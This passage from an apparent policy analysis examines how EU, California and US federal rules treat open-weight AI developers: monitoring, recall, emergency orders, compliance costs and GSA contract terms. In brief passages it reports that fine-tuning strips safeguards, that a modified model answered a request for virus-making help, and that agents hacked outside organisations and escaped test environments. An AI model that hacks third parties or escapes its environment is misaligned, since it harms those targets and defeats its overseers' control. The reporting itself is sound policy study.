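None of the three texts requires a developer to observe everything people do with its model. Such a rule would amount to a ban on open-weight release. The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring, and many of the methods it gives as examples do not require access to prompts. A developer can collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, and search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. If it also hosts the model, it must monitor that service.

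These methods will miss much of the worst misuse. Moonshot can look for suspicious requests on its own platform, but someone planning an attack has good reason to use a private copy. Finding no misuse on the platform is therefore weak evidence that nobody is misusing the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges this difficulty and encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

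Incident reporting depends on the same limited view. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
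| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Both American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An open-weight developer can meet these deadlines and still not hear of most incidents. The Code tries to prevent wilful ignorance by requiring developers to follow media and police reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell modifiers and users where to report incidents. The simplest way is to put a contact address in the model card, since modified versions often link back to it. A developer that has a commercial agreement with a cloud host can also require incident notices in the contract, because the host may have logs the developer lacks.

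Developers may find it harder to close an incident case than to open one. The Code requires them to send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, which includes taking measures to reduce the related systemic risk. It is unclear which measures would count if an attacker still has a working copy of the model. The AI Office would probably accept a corrected version and a public warning, but under a strict reading of the Code, the developer could be sending updates for years.

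SB 53 handles changes to published weights better than the FRONTIER Act does. Under SB 53, unauthorised modification counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition missing from the FRONTIER Act.

### Withdrawal and recall

If the risks of a released model become unacceptable, the Code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". The developer can partly withdraw the model by deleting its own files, closing its hosted service and asking repositories and cloud companies to remove their copies. It can also put a stricter licence on future versions, but people who received the model under Apache 2.0 keep their rights because that licence is irrevocable.

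A model cannot really be recalled once its weights are public. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to" get it back, take it out of service or disable it, so by analogy, a public request to delete the weights might formally count as a recall of a model. Companies with legal departments would often comply, but the people most likely to misuse the model would not. This matters more since August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, those powers include recalls.

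### What an emergency order could achieve

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and the developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of risk. SB 53 contains no comparable power.

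An order would be most useful before publication. The Secretary could limit it to "particular means or channels of access", and so allow a hosted service while forbidding the release of the weights. But the Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and the order binds the developer only once officials have served it. A developer acting in bad faith could upload the weights before then. The bill allows the Secretary to skip the notice if the danger is too imminent, and an announced release date would be a good reason to do so.

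Once the weights are public, the order has much less effect. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The developer would have to take down its files and stop serving the model. A repository that knowingly kept the developer's page online would probably be participating in the suspended deployment. But a cloud company that downloaded the weights months earlier and sells access independently is not obviously acting in concert with anyone. The same is true of private users, and the order would also be hard to enforce against foreign hosts.

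An order under the bill automatically covers versions of the suspended model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This stops a developer from releasing the same model under a new name. However, the wider coverage does not bind any additional people, so an unrelated firm can keep using its fine-tuned version.

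The Secretary could serve that firm with a separate order only if it is a frontier developer. On the narrow reading of that definition, a firm that only fine-tunes someone else's model isn't one, so the Secretary could not stop it. Congress could solve this by letting emergency orders name hosts and modifiers without giving them any other duties.

The compute threshold also limits the Secretary's power to issue orders. Kimi K3 probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the Secretary could not issue an order against Moonshot even if K3 turned out to be dangerous.

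A person who violates an order that binds them would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. These penalties would give a developer strong reason to comply, but they would not affect copies held by strangers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That bill has the same limit, because a government can switch off a model on known servers but would have to find every private copy before shutting those down.

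### How well safeguards survive modification

The case for doing the safety work before release rests on evidence that built-in safeguards do not last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, but in 2025 AISI found they were still not enough to stop quick and cheap modification.

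There is similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with weakened safeguards appeared after its release. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese open-weight model how to make a dangerous virus, and it answered. The test showed that the model no longer refused the request, but only an expert evaluation could establish whether the answer would have worked.

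Some safeguards last longer than others. Prompt filters and account limits are not part of the weights, so they disappear as soon as someone runs the model elsewhere. Trained refusals remain until someone removes them with further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should give longer-lasting protection, because an attacker then has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. The Code lists such filtering among its examples, but notes that it takes more effort to reduce biological risks without harming useful biomedical abilities. Filtering is even harder for cyber risks, because a model that can find a flaw to repair it can usually find it for an attacker too.

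The delay between closed and open models gives defenders some protection, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that the gap in cyber capability is four months. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stayed at four months, defenders had until about August to prepare for open models of similar strength. This date is rough, because a sudden jump may take longer to copy.

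### What developers do in practice

Most open-weight developers do not test for these risks in a way that fits open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), argues that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to published weights. It proposes approaches for open-weight models, numbered PE1 onwards, and compares them with how 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 were evaluated. Only one family fulfilled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

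This is strong evidence of a gap in practice, but it does not show that 36 developers broke the law. No statute requires RAND's approaches, and all of these releases came before the Commission could impose fines. The count also weights all model families equally, from minor research models to ones that millions of people have downloaded.

Özcan and colleagues found similar differences when they compared individual developers as of July 2025. Some companies had robust safety protocols and others had no structured framework. Meta had updated its framework, but released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without tests of dangerous capabilities. It has since signed the Code, which requires much more for systemic-risk models.

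Some evidence from 2026 also suggests that capability has improved faster than safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind in safety. The evaluation covered only one model, and better safety results would not have solved the problem of modified copies.

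### Staged release

The usual proposal is to evaluate models more strictly as they become more capable and to release them in stages. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. The Code's examples of safeguards include staged access, such as "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

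A developer would first test the model internally with its safeguards removed, then offer it to vetted users through a hosted service, then to everyone, and publish the weights last. It could stop at any point before publishing them. The hosted stages show how people use the model and give defenders time to prepare, but they cannot replace the internal tests, because hosted users never get the version without safeguards. The stages also need to be long enough to be useful. Moonshot unveiled K3 eleven days before releasing the weights, about a third of the time the Code considers appropriate for a single evaluation.

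Competition is the biggest problem for this proposal. Within weeks of OpenAI's delayed release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer. If a careful developer waits six months while a rival publishes an equally capable model, the public gains almost no safety and the careful developer loses users. A delay therefore makes most sense for a model that is clearly ahead of all other open models. A long delay would achieve little for a model that only matches them, unless all developers had to observe it.

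A binding rule could require that, but regulators would need to decide how much testing each model deserves. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026), an article in *Science*, points out that they have no established method for this. Without one, they could require too little testing of dangerous models or too much of harmless ones. The Code's rule for similarly safe models is a workable start because it ties the amount of testing to a comparison that developers can make and the AI Office can check.

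### Whether restriction could reduce safety

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a more basic objection to restricting open weights, which is that people who lose access will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or suppliers outside Western rules rather than stop using AI. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, without a matching reduction in risk.

The argument is strongest for countries with few alternatives. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. A government elsewhere can download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers, but without open weights it would have to send its data abroad. He also notes that fine-tuning services offered by closed developers can weaken their models' safeguards, so withholding weights would solve only part of the problem. A closed developer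 can, however, cut off the customer.

Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. He cites chip smuggling under export controls and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not what would happen if developers withheld the weights of their most capable models. If nobody publishes weights with a particular dangerous ability, unofficial copies can come only from theft. This objection is weaker if other developers soon publish equally capable weights, as Chinese laboratories have often done. Gomes's argument therefore works well against one country restricting models that are already common, but poorly against withholding a model that is more capable than every open one.

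Supporters of openness add that outsiders can find and repair flaws. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. The repair argument is persuasive for accidental flaws, because most users want the repaired version, but much less so for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep the old one.

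Gomes proposes instead moving some of the controls from the weights to the chips. Under an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, chips could produce verifiable records of large training runs or limit the computing power available to anyone who refuses verification. He acknowledges difficulties with older hardware, verification at scale and civil liberties. Small models are especially hard to control this way because people can already run and modify them on ordinary computers that have no such controls. Chip-level checks might eventually help with the largest open models, which need a server full of AI chips, but a developer publishing weights today cannot rely on them.

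## Estimating what compliance costs a small developer

A small developer that publishes an ordinary general-purpose model under a standard open licence can probably meet its EU duties for a few tens of thousands of dollars, nearly all of it staff time. The cost rises to a million dollars or more once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, because the developer must then test for dangerous capabilities and find outside evaluators. Both figures are rough because no developer appears to have published what it spent on complying with these laws. The available numbers are forecasts, many from organisations with a stake in the answer.

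### Published estimates

The most detailed forecast is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter duties on general-purpose models. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collects official and industry figures. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, received estimates of audit costs when it consulted on AI accountability.

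| Cost item | Published figure | Who produced it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | €20,000–30,000 per high-risk system | European Commission, 2021 | Proposed the AI Act |
| Quality management system | About €330,000 | European Commission, 2021 | Proposed the AI Act |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500–644,042 per model | The Future Society | Wanted binding rules |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162–410,201 per model | The Future Society | Wanted binding rules |
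| Outside audit | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | US Chamber of Commerce, to NTIA | Represents businesses that would pay |
| Regular reports to a regulator | 333 hours a year per firm | US Commerce Department, in Rinehart | Proposed the reporting rule |
| Regular reports to a regulator | $570,000–815,500 a year | Head of a crypto-payments company, in Rinehart | Thought the official figure too low |

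The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft of the AI Act, not the final text. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that five extra people would spend three months on evaluations, and it added a third to that time for every tenfold increase in compute. It used San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times European ones, so a startup in Paris might pay much less. But the five people are in addition to a safety-testing team that The Future Society assumed the developer already has. RAND's study of 37 open-weight model families suggests that many developers have no such team, and they would have to build one.

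The memo's main estimate is that compliance costs between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. This range is of little use to a small developer, because the memo includes €41 million of staff costs for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022. It also assumes that the developer buys its own chips.

Some much higher percentages come from studies of AI systems rather than models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of a system, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. It uses them to argue that software should take over compliance work. Neither figure applies to a developer that only publishes weights, and nor does the €330,000 for quality management, which the final Act does not require from the provider of an ordinary general-purpose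 model.

Estimates of reporting time vary even more. The Commerce Department expected a proposed rule on quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which gives the 333 hours per company in the table. Three industry groups replied that this was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots for estimates, and their first-year figures ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, but these are guesses not based on any company's accounts.

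Legislatures tend to estimate only the government's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a fiscal note on an earlier version of the bill, gave no figure for developers' costs. It put the state Department of Justice's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million annually after that, for eight staff and outside consultants.

### What an audit might cost

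The cost of an audit depends on how thorough it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. A limited audit takes at least a few weeks and relies mainly on querying the model through an interface. A moderate audit takes months and includes reviewing internal documents and interviewing staff. The two highest levels involve continuing oversight, and the top one is designed to detect a company actively deceiving its auditors.

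The paper gives no prices, but its lead author runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and AVERI's budget shows what expert staff cost. According to Fortune (2026), it wants $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years:

$13 million / (14 × 2) ≈ $464,000 per person per year

That is about $230 an hour, including overheads. If an auditor assigns four people, a limited audit of six weeks costs about $210,000, which fits the Chamber of Commerce's estimate. A moderate audit of six months costs about $930,000, and continuing verification costs about $1.9 million a year. The last figure is probably too low because, according to the paper, the lead auditor is likely to bring in many subcontractors.

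Few developers have to buy an audit yet. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, and only from large developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The June discussion draft in Congress would have made large developers pay for two audits a year. The FRONTIER Act reduced this to one and limited continuing verification to developers in the very large tier.

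Tests of dangerous capabilities also vary widely in size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much a model helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For one of its models, Amazon had three experts score answers to 120 prompts. If each expert spent 20 minutes per prompt, the scoring would take 120 hours and cost about $28,000. The paper's own trial involved 527 teams and 67 experts, which few small developers could afford to copy.

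Several other items have no published price. A developer far from any threshold can settle its legal classification with a single multiplication, while one close to 10^25 FLOP may need a few days of a lawyer's time. The training-data summary is cheap if the developer kept records and expensive otherwise. Weight security may cost an open-weight developer nothing extra if the Code of Practice exempts its model because it is less capable than one already available for download.

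### Three development budgets

Suppose compliance costs every developer $1 million. That would be 20% of a $5 million development budget, 1% of a $100 million budget and 0.05% of a $2 billion budget. If the rules worked this way, the smallest developer would probably have to give up the model or leave the market.

The exemptions and tiers change this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million, or $1 million for every 10^24. If each developer spends a third of its budget on the final training run, the three end up in different categories:

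| Budget | Training compute | Duties | Estimated cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | EU copyright policy and training-data summary | $35,000 | 0.7% |
| $100 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | All EU duties for systemic-risk models | $1.5 million | 1.5% |
| $2 billion | 6.7 × 10^26 | EU duties, state laws and the FRONTIER Act's large tier (bill) | $3 million | 0.15% |

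**The $5 million developer** uses Apache 2.0 and spends 150 hours on the two documents at AVERI's hourly rate. If it chose a licence that didn't meet the EU's conditions, it would also need documentation for the authorities and for downstream firms. This extra documentation would add about $70,000 at the top of the Commission's range, bringing the total to 2% of the budget. A developer outside the EU would also have to pay a representative there.

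**The $100 million developer** faces the highest compliance costs relative to its budget. The Future Society's figures imply a cost of €0.98 million to €1.41 million for a model of this size, plus several hundred hours of reporting. The developer has no duties under the American frontier laws, but this saves it little because the EU duties are the expensive ones.

The estimate for **the $2 billion developer** adds a moderate audit. If the developer's revenue stayed below $50 million over 36 months, the FRONTIER Act would not require the audit, and the total would fall to about $2 million. Continuing verification starts only at $10 billion in AI spending, and $1.9 million is 0.02% of that amount.

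These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the middle developer would still pay the largest share. Its position may also worsen. At today's assumed prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million, so a $1 million compliance bill is 10% of the cost of the run. If the price of computing falls by three quarters while experts' salaries stay the same, that figure will rise to 40%.

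### Penalties

The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a small commercial developer, losing the European market could hurt more than a moderate fine.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million.

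The FRONTIER Act would be harsher because its penalty of up to $1 million per violation accrues daily. A developer that published its transparency report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The daily maximum rises to $10 million for breaching an emergency order. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the reporting and audit duties alongside the U.S. attorney general, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

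The $5 million developer in the example faces only the EU penalty, but the maximum fine of €15 million is more than three times its budget. Wrongly claiming the open-source exemption would save it about $70,000. If the fine were the maximum, the expected penalty would exceed that saving at any chance of being fined above half a percent. A regulator would probably impose much less for a first paperwork mistake.

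### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Several small open-weight developers have signed the EU Code, so they can evidently meet its demands. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories as of September 2026. Besides Mistral, they include the German companies Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs and the French companies Pleias and LINAGORA, all of which have published model weights. Signing commits a developer with an ordinary model to little beyond documentation and copyright measures, because the safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

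Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*. Meta also claimed the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", TechInformed reported.

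Refusing to sign the GPAI Code of Practice does not necessarily save money. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get more predictable enforcement, focused on whether they follow the Code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes official guidance that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect smaller fines. A small firm without its own legal department will usually find it cheaper to follow the Code than to design an alternative.

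The Chinese laboratories' absence from the list is weaker evidence than a refusal would be. The Allen Institute for AI is also absent, although its Olmo models are fully open and it publishes far more than the Code requires.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their weights, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, and more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions.

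A small open-weight developer is therefore most likely to hear from the AI Office about copyright, so it should finish its training-data summary and copyright policy first. If it does not answer, it gets another request and then risks a fine for failing to respond.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether the rules cover them, drafted their documents and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm sells representation to such providers, so it benefits if they take the requests seriously. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms, so a dissatisfied customer can now report a developer whose documentation is missing.

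The most prominent inquiries concern closed models. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

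The Commission had still not announced a fine at that point. The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to go further and use model evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to verify developers' claims about compute and test results, since the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement in October. The number of copyright requests suggests that paperwork is the easiest thing for a small office to check, so a developer that waits to comply may still be taking a risk.

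### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to reduce compliance work is to reuse documents across models. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a preliminary paper of April 2025, would let a developer apply one copyright policy and one set of governance measures to all its models, but would require separate technical documentation, a data summary and a risk assessment for each distinct model. The Code supplies a standard form for the documentation and lets small and mid-sized firms give less detail in their safety reports.

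Developers that train above the American threshold can also reuse documents across borders. CSIS found that nearly all the rules it compared include a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation, so one framework with short annexes for each jurisdiction should cover most of the work.

None of this helps much with evaluations, the largest item for a developer above 10^25 FLOP, but shared testing could. Trials of how much a model helps novices need a control group that works without the model, and several developers could use the same one. Four developers running separate trials would need eight groups of participants, but only five if they shared a control group. They could also share private test questions and panels of experts. Each developer would still have to provide a version of its own model without safeguards.

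Government testing would remove even more of the cost. The White House review could provide it, but that review excludes open-weight models. Government testing would also need funding. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission on frontier AI would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. Fees proportional to revenue would spare small developers, but a flat fee could cost them more than hiring their own evaluator.

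AI may make some of this work cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. This seems realistic for documents and standard tests. Automation will reduce the cost of audits less, because the customer is paying for someone independent to check the developer's account.

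Exempting small firms from the safety duties altogether would be cheaper still, but subsidising their tests is safer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that an exemption could miss risky models from small companies such as DeepSeek.

### Firms that cannot pay and firms that choose not to

Cost is a poor excuse for most missing paperwork. A startup that can spend $5 million on a model can afford $35,000 for its copyright policy and data summary, though it may not have anyone who knows what to write. A volunteer project with donated computing time has a better excuse, since it may have no cash.

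The summary costs little to write, but it may lead to expensive lawsuits by showing rights holders whom to sue. A developer that used data of doubtful legality could therefore deliberately leave out details. Euractiv reported that many laboratories had published only sketchy summaries or none, but their reasons are unknown.

A firm is most likely to be unable to afford the safety duties if it has just crossed 10^25 FLOP with a cheap training run and has no testing staff. Even such a firm can usually foresee the cost, because it chooses the size of the run in advance, and it can keep the run below the threshold if it cannot afford the evaluations.

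Meta has no such problem, and its stated objections to the Code concern legal uncertainty and scope, not expense. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's safety framework did not commit it to publishing assessments, so publishing none for its most advanced open models in 2025 was consistent with its policy. Moonshot's reasons are harder to judge because it has not publicly explained why it has not signed the Code. But its annual recurring revenue exceeded $100 million by April 2026, so less than a week's revenue would have covered the $1.5 million in the example.

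Subsidised testing would help the startup just above the threshold, but it would give Meta and Moonshot no new reason to comply, because neither is short of money for evaluations. The risk of fines or of losing customers matters more to them.

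## Meeting the terms of a US federal contract

Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the US federal government buys through, has added a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, to contracts for products built on large language models. A developer that only publishes its weights almost certainly has no duties under this clause. The integrator that builds a product on those weights has many, and it usually has to meet them without the developer's help. It can do this fairly easily with an American model, but the terms are unclear for a model that an American firm has fine-tuned from a Chinese one.

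### When the clause applies

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which changes an agency's purchasing rules for a group of contracts and takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the rulemaking will include public comment, but its dates are unknown. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent.

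*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) instructs GSA's buyers to use changed language in solicitations issued on or after the date it takes effect. A contracting officer, the official who acts for the government in a contract, may also add the language to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. An integrator with an older contract can therefore ask for more money or time before accepting the clause.

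The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. An assistant for caseworkers at a federal benefits agency meets both conditions. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause automatically drops out of the contract if the contractor uses language models only in its internal systems, for example to draft invoices, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise.

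The clause also applies when other agencies buy through GSA. According to Alston & Bird (2026), it was written for GSA's government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November.

The Pentagon also awards contracts under its own rules. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in October the Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying AI. For a firm bidding for a Pentagon contract, these documents are a better starting point than GSA's clause. Open licences such as Apache 2.0 suit the January instruction well because they impose no usage policy that the integrator would have to negotiate away.

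### What the prime contractor must do

The prime contractor, here the integrator, is responsible for carrying out the clause. Its main duties are:

- **Vetting:** make its best efforts to check subcontractors before choosing them and while they work.
- **Violations:** tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- **Changes:** give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that makes the model more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its task.
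- **Accuracy:** make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Configuration:** supply guidance, documentation and technical means where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model.
- **Proof:** show compliance through the terms in its subcontracts, subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks.

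The government may run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. If the government terminates an order because the contractor failed to perform, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value. The most it could owe on a $400,000 order is $100,000. A small integrator could afford this, but it should keep the amount in reserve or insure against it.

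The integrator can't avoid these duties through its own terms of service, because the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. The clause probably doesn't change the integrator's licence from the model's developer, who hasn't signed the federal contract. If that licence is restrictive, the contract might require something the licence forbids. A standard open licence avoids most of this risk.

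Government data includes what the agency enters into the model and what the model generates for it. The final text excludes from this category both technical information the system generates and background data, which is material the contractor already had or developed independently of the contract. The integrator should therefore still own a searchable database of benefits law that it built for earlier customers.

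The clause also defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. For example, someone reading server logs might notice that caseworkers in one city had suddenly started asking about forged medical certificates, and could infer a fraud investigation even if no prompt mentioned one. The developer of a downloaded model never sees such logs, but a cloud host might.

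### From a ban on foreign components to duties that follow the data

The clause began as an attempt to make contractors use American AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In April 2025 it told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. They were also to prevent vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent.

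GSA's first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI from OMB but turned the memorandum's preference into a ban. GSA released it on 6 March 2026 through the process for updating Schedule contracts rather than normal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes the draft's prohibition on any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities" and warns that this included components of foreign open-source models.

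Very few products could have met that requirement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP, 2026) pointed out that even American companies use foreign training data, developers abroad and open-source components written by international communities. A strict reading would have excluded an American model because one programmer in Canada had written part of the software that runs it.

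The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of models "developed, managed, and operated by an entity incorporated in the U.S.", according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. This was close to OMB's original wording. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the draft also allowed incidental foreign components. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, such as protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before termination.

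But the June draft created a new problem for open models. It assigned duties to four roles: the model's developer, its operator, the system's integrator and the service provider. Each had to accept terms and attest to its compliance, even if it was not part of the government contract. The developer of a published model would have had to accept rules on data it would never receive. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the obligations unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026), and ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to exempt those that do not host a service.

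The final text drops the four roles and ties the duties to government data:

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | Products with a language model as a material feature, if it handles government data |
| Foreign models | Banned, including components | Preference for American models; incidental foreign components allowed | Terms on origin and control remain, with relief for two kinds of open technology |
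| Terms pass to | Service providers | Developer, operator, integrator and service provider | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Government may suspend use | – | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |

### Nvidia's and Palantir's objections

Nvidia and Palantir, at opposite ends of the supply chain, both objected to the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Nvidia, which publishes open models, argued that the draft would exclude such models from federal contracts because their publishers could not fulfil the terms that contractors would have to pass to them. Nvidia also cited an industry letter defending open-weight models. The company's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

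GSA largely accepted this. It now defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that uploaded its weights to Hugging Face two years earlier does neither, so the integrator does not have to pass terms to it or collect an attestation from it.

A developer can still become a subcontractor if it does more than publish a model. If Nvidia sold the integrator a support contract and Nvidia's engineers looked at agency prompts to diagnose a fault, the clause would probably apply to Nvidia. That is reasonable, because Nvidia would then have government data to protect and could accept the terms as part of a paid contract.

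Palantir, which sells a platform through which agencies can use other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. It said the idea that a platform firm should meet the rule's standards for models it doesn't control is "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also argued that a contractor reselling someone else's model can't guarantee the model's neutrality or stop its provider from having staff review what users write.

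The final text addresses Palantir's concerns only in part. The prime contractor has to make efforts to secure accurate answers but doesn't have to guarantee them. It is still responsible for carrying out the clause, and the government can suspend the model for any reason. GSA also released publishers, so the prime contractor has no subcontractor to share responsibility for a downloaded model, even if the assistant gives caseworkers wrong answers because of a flaw in the model's training.

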